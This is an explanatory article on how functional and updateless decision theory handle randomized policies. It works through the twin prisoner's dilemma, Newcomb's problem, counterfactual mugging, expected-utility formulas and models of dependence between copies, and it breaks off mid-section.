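# Mixed and randomized policies in functional and updateless decision theory

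## What are functional and updateless decision theory, and what is a randomized policy?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will result. The usual advice is to maximize expected utility: for each option, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and take the option with the largest sum. Most people in the field accept this, but they disagree about which probabilities to use, and in particular about what an agent should assume about the rest of the world when it considers each option. The answer makes no difference in most everyday choices. It starts to matter when the world contains a copy of the agent, or someone who has predicted the agent well, because the agent's choice is then correlated with facts that the choice does not cause.

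Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are two proposals for such cases. Dai introduced UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The main statement of FDT is *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes FDT as a generalization of Dai's theory. In both theories, an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of a procedure that its copies also run and that its predictors may already have worked through.

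### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. Each must cooperate or defect, in separate rooms and without communication, and each knows that the other reasons in the same way from the same considerations. Yudkowsky and Soares set these payoffs (the dollars stand for utility, so the second million is worth as much as the first):

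| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | agent nothing, twin $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | agent $1,001,000, twin nothing | $1,000 each |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent considers only what her act causes. Her act can't affect her twin in the other room, so she treats her twin's behaviour as fixed. If the twin cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 × p and defecting is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and they get $1,000 each.

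Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent treats her own act as evidence and picks the act she would be happiest to learn she had chosen. She cooperates, because if she learned that she had cooperated, she would infer that her twin had too and expect $1,000,000, whereas if she learned that she had defected, she would expect $1,000.

A follower of FDT also cooperates, but for a different reason. She believes that she and her twin are going through the same reasoning, and asks what that reasoning should conclude. If it favours cooperating, both of them cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If it favours defecting, both defect and she gets $1,000. No conclusion leads to $1,001,000, so she leaves that cell of the table out of her comparison.

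Many people think she is wrong. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) favour cooperation but acknowledge that many decision theorists consider defection rational even against a perfect copy, since defecting gives a better result whatever the copy does. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls FDT's advice in the twin case "insane". Questions about randomizing arise mostly for those who already favour cooperation or are at least willing to consider its implications.

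EDT and FDT agree about the twins, but they disagree about a case that Yudkowsky and Soares use, in which a homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor drafts a letter asking her for $1,000, and sends it only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will not. Once she has the letter, a follower of EDT pays, because paying is then evidence that the house is sound. A follower of FDT doesn't pay, because her decision procedure, which the predictor has studied, affects whether the letter is sent but not whether the house has termites.

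### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for the relation that holds for twins and predictors but not for termites. They explain it with two calculators, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, an observer can be fairly sure that the other does too, even if they are on opposite sides of the globe and differ in design, because both displays depend on the same sum. In general, when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviours subjunctively depend on that function.

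Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. A scribe in Paris who copies down what a calculator displays would have written something else if the calculator had displayed something else. Coincidence does not count, so if the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors are not dependent in this sense. Buying a green one for Paris would have left the Tokyo one pink.

The relation can also hold between an agent and a predictor who is not a copy of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor with 99% accuracy has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take it alone, and has left it empty otherwise. She made her prediction by modelling the agent's decision function, so a follower of FDT imagines the prediction changing with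 the function's output. The follower expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, and therefore takes one.

FDT differs from CDT in what the agent imagines changing. Yudkowsky and Soares borrow the distinction from philosophy between a type and its tokens (the word "banana" contains three tokens of one type, the letter a). A CDT agent imagines a change in the token, this particular physical act, and lets only the act's effects change with it. An FDT agent imagines a change in the type, the output that its decision function gives on this input, so every act and forecast that comes from that output changes too.

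Nobody has a settled method for working out what would happen if a function returned a different output from its actual one, and Yudkowsky and Soares name this as FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. Logic fixes a function's outputs, so an agent whose function returns "cooperate" and who asks what would happen if it returned "defect" is asking about an impossibility, much as if she asked what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were 3159. Schwarz points out that in mathematics anything follows from a false supposition, so if FDT's suppositions worked that way, an agent could conclude that Newcomb's second box would hold a million dollars, or a round square. Soares and Levinstein add that FDT lacks a notion of similarity between algorithms, which it needs. The lack of a settled method probably does little harm with an exact twin, since any sensible method will have the twin's output change along with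 the agent's own, but the problem grows as the resemblance gets looser.

### Choosing a rule before looking

Dai begins with reasoning close to FDT's. An AI's decision algorithm S receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. If S returns Y on X, then every program that calls S on that input receives Y, as does every program that calls a logically equivalent subroutine on it. S should return the output whose consequences across all these programs it most prefers.

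An ordinary agent revises its probabilities in light of what it observes and then chooses. Dai's theory is updateless because its agent skips the revision. Counterfactual mugging, one of Dai's examples, shows how this changes the agent's choice. Someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, a predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000 if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. An agent that has seen heads and updated on it sees only a loss of $100, so it refuses. Judged from before the toss, with a reliable predictor, being an agent that pays has an expected value of $4,950, which is half of $10,000 minus half of $100. The UDT agent therefore pays even after seeing heads.

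An agent using the first version of UDT still picks an output for one observation at a time, which can lead to a worse outcome. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. She also simulates the agent's answer to the other face of the coin, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. An agent that sees heads and considers only that case may expect that it would choose $10 on tails, and so choose $10 on heads too. An agent that compares all four complete rules chooses $20 on both faces, because choosing $10 on both earns less and the two rules that give different answers earn nothing.

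The revised version, UDT 1.1, works in this second way. According to *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011), the algorithm computes the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs before it consults any input. It then finds the best mapping and looks up what that mapping prescribes for the input it received.

Whether an agent updates on its observations is a separate question from how it reasons about copies of itself. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) classifies theories by the kind of supposition they use (evidential, causal or functional) and by whether the agent conditions on its observation before choosing. An updateless agent that uses causal supposition still defects against an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. UDT is closer to evidential decision theory, according to LessWrong, whereas FDT adapts the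 formal methods of causal decision theory, but both lead to cooperation with an exact copy.

### Policies, distributions and draws

In all these examples the agent chooses a definite act. It could instead choose a probability for each act, and describing that requires a few terms.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns to each possible observation an action, or a probability for each action. "Take $20 whichever face comes up" is a policy. A *randomized policy* gives more than one action a positive probability after some observation, as in "cooperate with probability 0.7" (game theorists call this a mixed strategy). The *chosen distribution* is the set of action probabilities that the policy fixes before anything random happens. The *draw* is the action one copy gets when it samples from that distribution. An agent who chose to cooperate with probability 0.7 and then defects has not changed her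 mind or made a mistake, because her decision was the distribution and defecting is one of its possible draws.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, build this order of events into a formal model. The agent first chooses a policy, which is a probability distribution over actions. That choice fixes the policies of the "dependants", which are parts of the world, such as twins and predictors, whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. A *dependence function* maps the agent's action probabilities to the dependant's. The agent and dependants then act, drawing each action independently from the relevant policy. A dependant whose function returns the agent's exact probabilities is in effect a copy of the agent. Other dependants match the agent's policy less closely. For example, a predictor might fill Newcomb's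 box with probability 0.75 for a one-boxer and 0.25 for a two-boxer. If she does this by tossing a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent or fill the box at random, then an agent who takes one box with probability p finds it full with probability 0.25 + 0.5p.

Two copies that choose the same distribution can draw from it separately or together. Suppose both twins choose to cooperate with probability one half. With *independent draws*, each twin flips her own fair coin, so both cooperate a quarter of the time, both defect a quarter of the time, and they act differently the remaining half. With a *shared draw*, both twins use the result of a single fair coin flip, so both cooperate half the time and both defect the other half. A person watching only one twin could not tell the two arrangements apart, because that twin cooperates half the time in either.

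The twins' choices are independent in this sense only given a fixed distribution. A spectator who doesn't know what probability of cooperating the twins settled on can learn about one from the other, even when they toss separate coins. If one twin cooperates, that is some evidence that the probability is high, and the other twin has the same probability. Once the spectator knows that the probability is one half, the result in one room carries no information about the result in the other.

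### What Yudkowsky and Soares say about chance

Yudkowsky and Soares say very little about copies that randomize. In their formal statement of FDT, the agent picks one action from a finite list, and the options do not include probabilities of acting. Their main remark, in the discussion of the calculators, is that a "nondeterministic" agent or a predictor working from a flawed model weakens the connection between prediction and action but does not remove it. They support this by noting that one calculator's answer remains good evidence of the other's, even though the observer may have hallucinated the number or a cosmic ray may have struck the circuitry.

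This is convincing for errors. Soares and Fallenstein similarly suggest that it seems prudent to cooperate with an opponent who is sure to match one's act 90% of the time. At the 2017 payoffs, cooperating with such an opponent is worth $900,000 and defecting $101,000, and cooperation is worth more as long as the match rate is above 50.05%. But two twins tossing fair coins are not much like two slightly unreliable calculators, because however one twin's coin lands, the other's act matches it half the time, as it would for two strangers. The word "nondeterministic" covers both rare faults and deliberate coin tosses. The tosses raise the objection that the dependence between the twins makes no difference if their draws are independent.

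In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a formulation in which the agent iterates over policies, which they define as mappings from observations to actions. They expect this to make a difference only in multi-agent dilemmas. This formulation brings FDT close to UDT 1.1, but it does not cover randomized policies, because each mapping assigns a single action to each observation. Chance comes up once more in the paper, in a story about a man fleeing Death, where a truly random coin would give him an even chance of escaping a perfect predictor. That story has only one agent and no copy with its own coin.

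The calculators are a good model of twins who reason their way to an act, because a sum has the same answer wherever anyone works it out. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares's agent does not imagine that her decision function could return different outputs on different days for the same input. But twins with coins can start from the same input, follow the same reasoning, and do opposite things. What do they still share after each has tossed her own coin?

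## How do the theories compute the value of a randomized policy?

In both theories, an agent works out the value of each policy and chooses one before any coin is tossed. The calculation for a randomized policy is almost the same as for a policy that fixes a definite act, so it's easiest to start with definite acts.

### The formula when acts are definite

McAllister writes UDT 1.1 as follows. The world is a list of programs, some of which call the agent's algorithm. A history E records how all the programs run, and a utility function U gives each history a number. The agent has a set of mappings to choose from, where a mapping f assigns one output to every input that the algorithm might receive. Finally, M(f, E) is the probability that history E occurs if the algorithm implements f. For any given f, these probabilities add up to 1. The value of a mapping is then

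EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), with the sum running over all histories E.

The mapping with the highest value is f\*, and on input X the algorithm returns f\*(X). The sum doesn't involve X, so an algorithm that stores f\* never has to compute the sum again.

The twin prisoner's dilemma needs only one program, which calls the algorithm twice with the same input, once for each room, and pays out according to the two answers. With one input and two possible outputs, there are two mappings. If f is "cooperate", M gives probability 1 to the history in which both twins cooperate, so EU(f) is $1,000,000. If f is "defect", both defect and EU(f) is $1,000. M gives probability 0 to the histories in which the twins act differently, because a mapping can't return two outputs for one input.

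M contains everything the agent believes about copies and predictors, but the formula doesn't specify how to obtain M. This omission doesn't matter when the copies are exact twins. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that supplies M, and leaves open how to handle logical uncertainty. McAllister adds that the agent doesn't need the source code of the world's programs, as long as it has some probability for each history given each mapping.

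M already accounts for chance outside the agent. In counterfactual mugging, for example, it divides probability between a history with heads and a history with tails. The formula does not yet include chance in the agent's own acts.

### Two ways to bring in chance

One way is to let the algorithm output a probability instead of an act. Each twin's procedure returns a number such as 0.7, and a device in her room uses that probability to choose between cooperation and defection. The formula doesn't need to change, because an output can be any kind of object. Dai's 2009 post includes an algorithm that outputs probabilities. It forecasts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn and earns a score for accuracy. But the example doesn't include the step of using a probability to choose an act at random.

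*Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step*, a 2017 LessWrong post, considers a man deciding whether to flee from Death. The man outputs a number X between 0 and 1. A separate process then generates a number Z, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and he flees if Z is less than X. If he outputs 0.7, he flees 70% of the time. The post argues that this only moves the randomness from inside the agent to outside, which shouldn't make any causal difference.

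FDT can take the same route. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, each decision D has a companion variable, the decision rule, which sets the probability of each act given what the agent observes. A follower of FDT computes

E[U | do(decision rule = d)]

for each rule d. The "do" means that she imagines setting the rule to d and then works out everything downstream of it. In the twin case, the graph has an arrow from her own rule to her twin's, because she treats her twin's policy as a logical consequence of hers. If she imagines setting her rule to "cooperate with probability 0.7", her twin's rule changes to match, and each twin's act then follows from her own rule. Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the formula ranges over single acts, so this is an extension of what they wrote, but a natural one.

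Dai uses a different method, which he introduced for the absent-minded driver problem. The algorithm stays deterministic, but each copy receives a random string as an extra input. The world program calls S(i) in one place and S(j) in another, where i and j are separate random strings, and the algorithm returns one act for some strings and another act for the rest. The 2023 paper on causal graphs mentions the same idea in a footnote. It normally restricts agents to deterministic policies, but says that anyone who wants a stochastic policy can let the agent observe a source of randomness before deciding.

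To see that the two methods agree, suppose each twin gets a string of three bits. There are eight such strings, all equally likely. Take a mapping that returns "cooperate" on six of them and "defect" on the other two. The twins' strings are independent, so there are 64 equally likely pairs:

- In 6 × 6 = 36 pairs, both twins cooperate.
- In 6 × 2 = 12 pairs, only the first cooperates, and in another 12 only the second does.
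- In 2 × 2 = 4 pairs, both defect.

An algorithm that outputs the number 0.75 leads to the same probabilities, since 36/64 is 0.75 squared. Every history has the same probability and utility under either method, so the expected utility is the same.

The argument works for any number of acts, observations and copies. Given an observation x, let π(a | x) be the share of strings on which the mapping returns act a. If several copies act in a history, its probability includes the product of one such share for each act. The same factors would appear if the algorithm had output the distribution π and the world had sampled from it. But the strings have to be uniform and independent of one another and of everything else in the world, and each call to the algorithm needs a fresh one. Short strings also limit the available probabilities. With three bits an agent can't cooperate with probability 0.7,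 and with ten bits the nearest she can get is 717/1024, or about 0.7002.

Many different mappings lead to the same distribution. With three-bit strings there are 256 mappings from strings to acts but only nine probabilities of cooperating, and 28 of the mappings give 0.75. So when the best policy is a randomized one, several mappings will tie for best under UDT 1.1. With independent strings, it doesn't matter how the tie is broken, even if the twins break it differently. One twin might defect on 000 and 001 and the other on 110 and 111, and of the 64 pairs of strings, both twins would still cooperate on 36, only one on 24, and neither on 4. With a shared string, the choice could matter a great deal. If one twin cooperated on the first four strings and the other on the last four, they would never do the same thing.

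The two methods give the same numbers but describe the twins differently. If the algorithm outputs 0.75, the twins have the same input and the same output, and their acts differ because of what happens after the output. If the algorithm receives a string, the twins share the mapping from inputs to acts, but may act differently because their inputs differ. The string method fits more easily with Yudkowsky and Soares's picture of a function that always gives the same answer to the same question.

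### The twin dilemma with probability p

Suppose now that both twins cooperate with probability p and draw independently. There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | p² | $1,000,000 |
| Agent cooperates, twin defects | p(1 − p) | nothing |
| Agent defects, twin cooperates | (1 − p)p | $1,001,000 |
| Both defect | (1 − p)² | $1,000 |

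Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding up gives

EU(p) = $1,000,000p² + $1,001,000p(1 − p) + $1,000(1 − p)².

After expanding the brackets, the coefficient of p² is 1,000,000 − 1,001,000 + 1,000, which is zero. The coefficient of p is 1,001,000 − 2,000, or 999,000, and $1,000 is left over. So

EU(p) = $1,000 + $999,000p.

This increases steadily with p, so the best policy is p = 1, which is to cooperate for certain and collect $1,000,000. Tossing a fair coin is worth $500,500, and each percentage point reduction in the probability of cooperating costs $9,990. An agent who can randomize therefore makes the same choice, and gets the same amount, as she would if she could only choose between the two definite acts.

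When a follower of FDT compares definite acts, she leaves out the $1,001,000 payoff for defecting alone. She has to include it when the twins flip separate coins, because their acts can then differ. But whatever p she picks, she is as likely to cooperate alone and get nothing as she is to defect alone. The average of those two payoffs is $500,500, which is also the average of the two payoffs for matching acts, $1,000,000 and $1,000.

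The squared terms cancel because of how Yudkowsky and Soares chose the payoffs. The twin's cooperation is worth $1,000,000 to the agent whatever she does, and her own defection is worth $1,000 to her whatever the twin does. Her payoff is the sum of these two parts, so its expected value is $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p). The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the parts are correlated, so a shared draw would give the same EU(p) as independent draws for every p.

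Most games don't have this property. If the agent gets a when both cooperate, b when she cooperates alone, c when she defects alone and d when both defect, then

EU(p) = d + (b + c − 2d)p + (a − b − c + d)p².

The squared term disappears only if a + d = b + c. Suppose the payoff for defecting alone rises to $1,500,000 and the other payoffs stay the same. Then EU(p) is $1,000 + $1,498,000p − $499,000p². Cooperating for certain is still best, but EU(p) is no longer linear, and independent draws are no longer equivalent to a shared one. At p = 0.5, each twin expects $625,250 with separate coins and $500,500 with a shared coin.

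So far the calculation has assumed that the twin's probability moves with the agent's. Now let the twin cooperate with probability q. At the original payoffs, the agent expects $1,000,000q + $1,000(1 − p). CDT and FDT agents both use this formula with the same independent draws, and they disagree only about when to substitute p for q. A CDT agent holds q fixed while she varies p, finds that cooperating only costs her money, and sets p to 0. An FDT agent substitutes p for q before she varies anything, and sets p to 1.

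*Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* shows the same difference in a case where the squared term remains. Its "Average Death" foresees the probability with which the man will flee to Aleppo, but not the result of his draw, and chooses a city by sampling independently from the same distribution. Survival is worth $1,000 and fleeing costs $1. If the man flees with probability x and Death goes to Aleppo with probability y, the expected utility is 1,000(x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y) − x. Under the philosopher James Joyce's equilibrium version of CDT, the man holds y fixed, finds the value of y that makes him indifferent between staying and fleeing, and only then requires y to equal x. This gives x = 999/2000. The FDT solution sets y = x first, so the expected utility becomes 1,999x − 2,000x², which is highest at x = 1999/4000.

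The two answers differ by about an eightieth of a cent, which is too little to be a reason for choosing between the theories. In the twin dilemma, though, the order of the same two steps determines whether the payoff is $1,000 or $1,000,000. The Death example also depends on the draws being independent. If Death could foresee Z as well as X, it would find the man every time, the value of the policy would be −x, and he should stay in Damascus.

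### A general model

The twin calculation is short because there are two players, each draws once, and their policies match exactly. Cooper and colleagues' model covers cases with any number of copies and predictors, who may act in sequence and may resemble the agent only loosely.

In their model, a decision problem is a set of states, some of which end the game. Each of the other states has a label saying which dependant acts there. The problem also includes a probability for each starting state, a transition function T giving the probability of each next state once someone has acted, and a utility for each final state. The calculation then runs as follows:

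1. The agent picks a distribution π₀, which gives each dependant j the distribution π_j = F_j(π₀), where F_j is her dependence function.
2. The game starts in a random state, and the dependant who acts there draws an act from her distribution.
3. The game moves to the next state according to T, and the last two steps repeat until it ends.

Each draw is independent of everything that happened earlier. A history is a sequence of states, s₀, s₁ and so on up to a final state, and its probability is the chance of starting in s₀ multiplied by the chance of each move that follows. Averaging the utility of the final state over all histories gives the ex ante expected utility:

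E[u | π₀] = Σ u(final state) × P(history | F(π₀)).

The game is assumed to end with probability 1 whatever the policies are, since otherwise some probability would belong to games that never pay out.

This has the same structure as the UDT 1.1 formula, a sum over histories of probability times utility, but it lays out the contents of M separately. The dependence functions hold the agent's beliefs about how other parts of the world vary with her policy, and the starting probabilities and T hold everything else. Oddly, the agent doesn't appear among those who act. Her own later behaviour counts as one more dependant, whose dependence function normally returns π₀ unchanged. If both twins have that function, the model reproduces $1,000 + $999,000p. For the predictor who fills Newcomb's box with probability 0.25 + 0.5p, the value is $1,000,000(0.25 + 0.5p) + $1,000(1 − p), or $251,000 + $499,000p,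 which is highest when the agent takes one box for certain.

Cooper and colleagues give a harder example, in which Dorothea and her twin Theodora are under arrest for robbing a bank. Theodora decides twice whether to cooperate, and a drug prevents her from remembering the first decision when she makes the second. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea decides once. She gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she defects alone and 0 if she cooperates alone.

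Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. This is what would result if Theodora imagined Dorothea's choice three times, with a separate draw each time, and then went along with the majority five times out of six. Theodora's two draws are independent given F(p), so she counts as cooperating with probability F(p)². Dorothea's payoffs split into two parts, as in the original dilemma: 3 if Theodora cooperates, plus 2 if Dorothea defects. Her expected utility is therefore

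EU(p) = 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)².

If Dorothea cooperates for certain, F is 5/6 and she expects 25/12, or about 2.08. If she defects for certain, F is 1/6 and she again expects 25/12. The best policy is p ≈ 0.88, with a value of about 2.19, and the worst is p ≈ 0.36, with a value of about 1.68. The effect of each player's act on the payoff doesn't depend on what the other does, so all of the curvature comes from the dependence function and from Theodora having to cooperate twice.

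In a second version of the story, with the same payoffs, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2, so if she settles on p, she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She thinks the probability that Theodora cooperates both times is also 0.8p + 0.1, which makes Theodora's probability of cooperating each time the square root of 0.8p + 0.1. The value is then 2.1 + 0.8p, so Dorothea should settle on cooperating for certain. An agent who knew only the payoffs, and that her twin was similar to her, couldn't tell which of these two problems she was in, so she needs to know the dependence function itself.

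The main version of the model has no observations, so a policy is a single distribution. In an appendix, Cooper and colleagues extend it by giving the agent one distribution for each observation, and the dependence functions take the whole list of distributions as input. This matches the way UDT 1.1 evaluates complete mappings. They leave observations out at first partly so that trivial differences don't break the dependence. For example, twins wearing shoes of different colours observe different things, but their policies may still be as closely related as if their shoes matched.

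### Is this FDT's standard?

Cooper and colleagues describe their measure as the evidential version of ex ante expected utility. The agent conditions on having a certain policy, and the dependence functions can include anything that policy is evidence about. They deliberately don't specify what produces the dependence. They contrast this with a causal version, using a predictor in Newcomb's problem who bases her forecast on the agent's genes. Committing to one box after she is born doesn't affect the forecast, so the agent should still take both boxes by the causal measure, but only one by the evidential measure. The two measures agree if all the dependence is causal from the ex ante standpoint.

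This is close to the intended standard for UDT, the more evidential of the two theories. LessWrong quotes Soares as recalling that Dai hopes for a way to condition on logical facts evidentially.

FDT is a less exact match, but a closer one than the disputes between EDT and FDT might suggest. In the termite letter case, a follower of EDT pays $1,000 and a follower of FDT refuses. Let t be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. An agent whose policy is to pay gets the letter only if the house is sound, so she expects to lose $1,000,000t + $1,000(1 − t). An agent whose policy is to refuse expects to lose $1,000,000t. Refusing is better, even by the evidential measure, because the choice of policy is no evidence about termites. The follower of EDT pays only because she updates on the letter before choosing, which someone who evaluates policies ex ante doesn't do.

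The theories still differ when a policy is evidence about something that doesn't subjunctively depend on it. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an imaginary lesion that makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1% of other people get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding the cancer $1,000,000. Suppose an agent takes a policy of smoking with probability p as evidence that she has the lesion with probability p. Her chance of avoiding cancer is then 0.99 − 0.98p, the policy is worth $990,000 − $979,000p, and she should never smoke. A follower of FDT would reject that dependence function, because the lesion isn't computing her decision. She would treat her chance of avoiding cancer as a constant c, so the policy is worth $1,000,000c + $1,000p, and she should smoke.

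It isn't clear how much this case should count against the evidential measure. A defender of EDT can reply that an agent who already feels the craving learns nothing more about the lesion from her own policy, so she would also use a constant. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the problem confused, because it works only if the agent doesn't know her own desires, and they recommend that philosophers abandon it. They also report that some functional decision theorists hope for an evidential form of FDT, in which the agent conditions on the logical fact that her decision function has a certain output. Nobody has yet defined the probabilities this would need.

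## Why does the dependence sit at the chosen distribution and not at the draw?

If twins settle on cooperating with probability 0.7 and toss separate coins, the calculations above treat their probabilities as moving together and their coins as independent. It isn't obvious that the link should stop at the probabilities, because in the usual examples an agent's output is an act, and her twin's act matches it exactly.

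The twins run the same function. It returns a probability of cooperating, such as 0.7, or, if each twin receives a random string or number (a *seed*), it assigns an act to every possible seed. The function doesn't affect which seed each twin receives, which depends on the coin or on whoever set up the game. Yudkowsky and Soares require an agent who imagines a different output to imagine changes in "all and only those things that subjunctively depend on" it. Both twins' probabilities and mappings from seeds to acts depend on the output, but their coins don't. So when one twin considers 0.8 in place of 0.7, she imagines that some seeds that would have led to defection now lead to cooperation for both twins, and that each twin still receives the same seed.

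If both coins land heads, the match is a coincidence, like two calculators both being pink. Soares and Levinstein argue that an agent controls what her twin's algorithm outputs because they run the same algorithm. That gives her control over how the twin's algorithm responds to heads, but not over whether the twin's coin lands heads.

### A game that copies win by differing

We can check this with a small game in which two copies of one agent sit in separate rooms and each chooses A or B. Each gets 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose the same. If nothing distinguishes the copies and neither has a random seed, they run the same function on the same input, so they make the same choice and always get 0. The effect of adding seeds depends on how the two seeds are related.

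Both copies use the same mapping, so each chooses A with the same probability p. If their seeds are independent, their choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 0.42 at p = 0.7 and has a maximum of 1/2 at p = 1/2.

An agent who placed the dependence at the draw would reason that if she draws A, her copy draws A too, so she would expect 0 from every policy. That is wrong, because with fair coins she would win half the time. She would also have no reason to prefer a fair coin to choosing A for certain, which does earn 0.

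Now give both copies the same seed. Whatever the mapping is, it returns the same act in both rooms, and they win nothing.

If the seeds are mirrored instead, one copy receives a number u between 0 and 1 and the other receives 1 − u. The mapping "A below one half, B otherwise" then wins with probability 1, failing only when u is exactly one half. Each copy still chooses A half the time, so to someone watching only one room, the choices would look like flips of a fair coin.

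Finally, if the rooms have the labels "1" and "2" instead of random numbers, the mapping "A on 1, B on 2" always wins.

| What the copies receive | A best mapping | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Independent seeds | A on half of the seeds | 1/2 |
| The same seed | any | 0 |
| Mirrored seeds, u and 1 − u | A below one half, B otherwise | 1 |
| Labels "1" and "2" | A on 1, B on 2 | 1 |

The agent and the theory she follows are the same in every row. Only the seeds differ, and whoever describes the problem has to specify how they are related. In Dai's version, the world program does this by passing the copies either separate strings or the same one. In FDT, this information belongs in the agent's model of the world. Neither theory has a rule that copies' draws are independent or that they match.

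The mirrored case also shows that the chosen distribution can be too coarse a description. The mapping "A below one quarter or above three quarters, B in between" also gives A a probability of one half, but u and 1 − u always fall in the same zone, so the copies always match and never win. Two policies with the same distribution can therefore earn different payoffs, 1 and 0. Strictly speaking, the dependence sits at the mapping from seeds to acts, which the distribution summarizes adequately when the draws are independent.

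### Why a match rate won't do

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes the resemblance between imperfect twins by a single number, the rate at which their acts match. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. Suppose the two decisions are 80% correlated. An FDT agent who supposes that her function returns "cooperate" takes her own cooperation as certain and her opponent's as 80% likely, so her expected payoff from cooperating is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8. If her opponent would also match her defection 80% of the time, her expected payoff from defecting is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2, so she cooperates.

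That is a sensible way to handle an opponent who sometimes makes mistakes, but it goes wrong for exact twins who toss fair coins. With a match rate of 50%, cooperating has an expected payoff of 4 and defecting has one of 7, so both twins defect and get 4 each. If each twin instead treats their probability of cooperating, p, as the same for both and varying together, her expected payoff is 4 + 3p, so she cooperates for certain and gets 7.

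The 50% match rate results from the policy the twins are following, so it is a mistake to treat it as a fixed fact about how alike they are. Twins who cooperate with probability p match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is one half at p = 1/2 and 1 at p = 0 or p = 1. The agent is choosing p, so she can't hold the match rate constant while she compares values of p.

### Choosing for one input at a time

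The labelled version of the game is essentially the example that led Dai to revise UDT. For the original version, UDT1, which picks an output for one input at a time, McAllister writes the value of an output Y on input X as

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where M(X, Y, E) is the probability of history E if the algorithm were to return Y on X. Dai had assumed that if each copy chose the best output in this way, taking account of its logical links with the others, the result would be the best overall mapping.

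In the game with labels, the copy with label 1 supposes that the algorithm returns A on "1". To work out whether it wins, it also has to know what the algorithm returns on "2", which the supposition doesn't settle. If it considers A and B equally likely there, both of its own options are worth 1/2. Suppose it breaks the tie alphabetically and picks A. The other copy reasons the same way with the labels exchanged and also picks A, so they lose.

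A copy that follows UDT1.1 compares the four complete mappings from labels to acts without using its own label. Two mappings give both copies the same act and earn 0, and the other two give them different acts and earn 1. The copy breaks the tie between the two winning mappings by choosing the first in alphabetical order, "A on 1, B on 2", and only then looks up its own label. Both copies must break the tie in the same way. If one follows "A on 1, B on 2" and the other follows the reverse, they can both end up choosing A.

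McAllister replied that UDT1 can already win this game. The formalism restricts M little, so the copy with label 1 can be certain that the other will choose B, and the copy with label 2 can be certain that the other will choose A. The first then chooses A, the second chooses B, and both beliefs are true. Critics objected that this puts the answer into M by hand, since a suitable M can make a UDT1 agent do anything. McAllister responded by listing three conditions on M that don't mention the right answer: the copy is certain what would follow from each output, its forecast for the output it actually gives is true, and its forecast for the other output is what would happen if someone interfered with that copy alone. In this game, only beliefs that lead to a win satisfy all three.

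The response is correct for this game, because matching choices can't satisfy the conditions. If both copies chose A, each would know that switching to B alone would win, and would switch. But the conditions don't rule out a bad result in general. In the earlier example, an agent picks $10 or $20 and gets nothing unless her answers to heads and tails agree. If the copy that sees heads is correctly certain that she would say $10 on tails, she will say $10 too. All the forecasts are true, but the agent gets half of what she could have had. Even in the game where the copies must choose differently, two sets of beliefs meet the conditions, and the copies need to share the same one. So McAllister showed only that some UDT1 agents coordinate, not that UDT1 leads an agent to coordinate.

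### Seeds as inputs

This repair matters much more for randomized policies than for labelled copies, because a seed is an input. A UDT1 copy with the seed 011 chooses the algorithm's output on 011 separately from its outputs on the other seven three-bit seeds.

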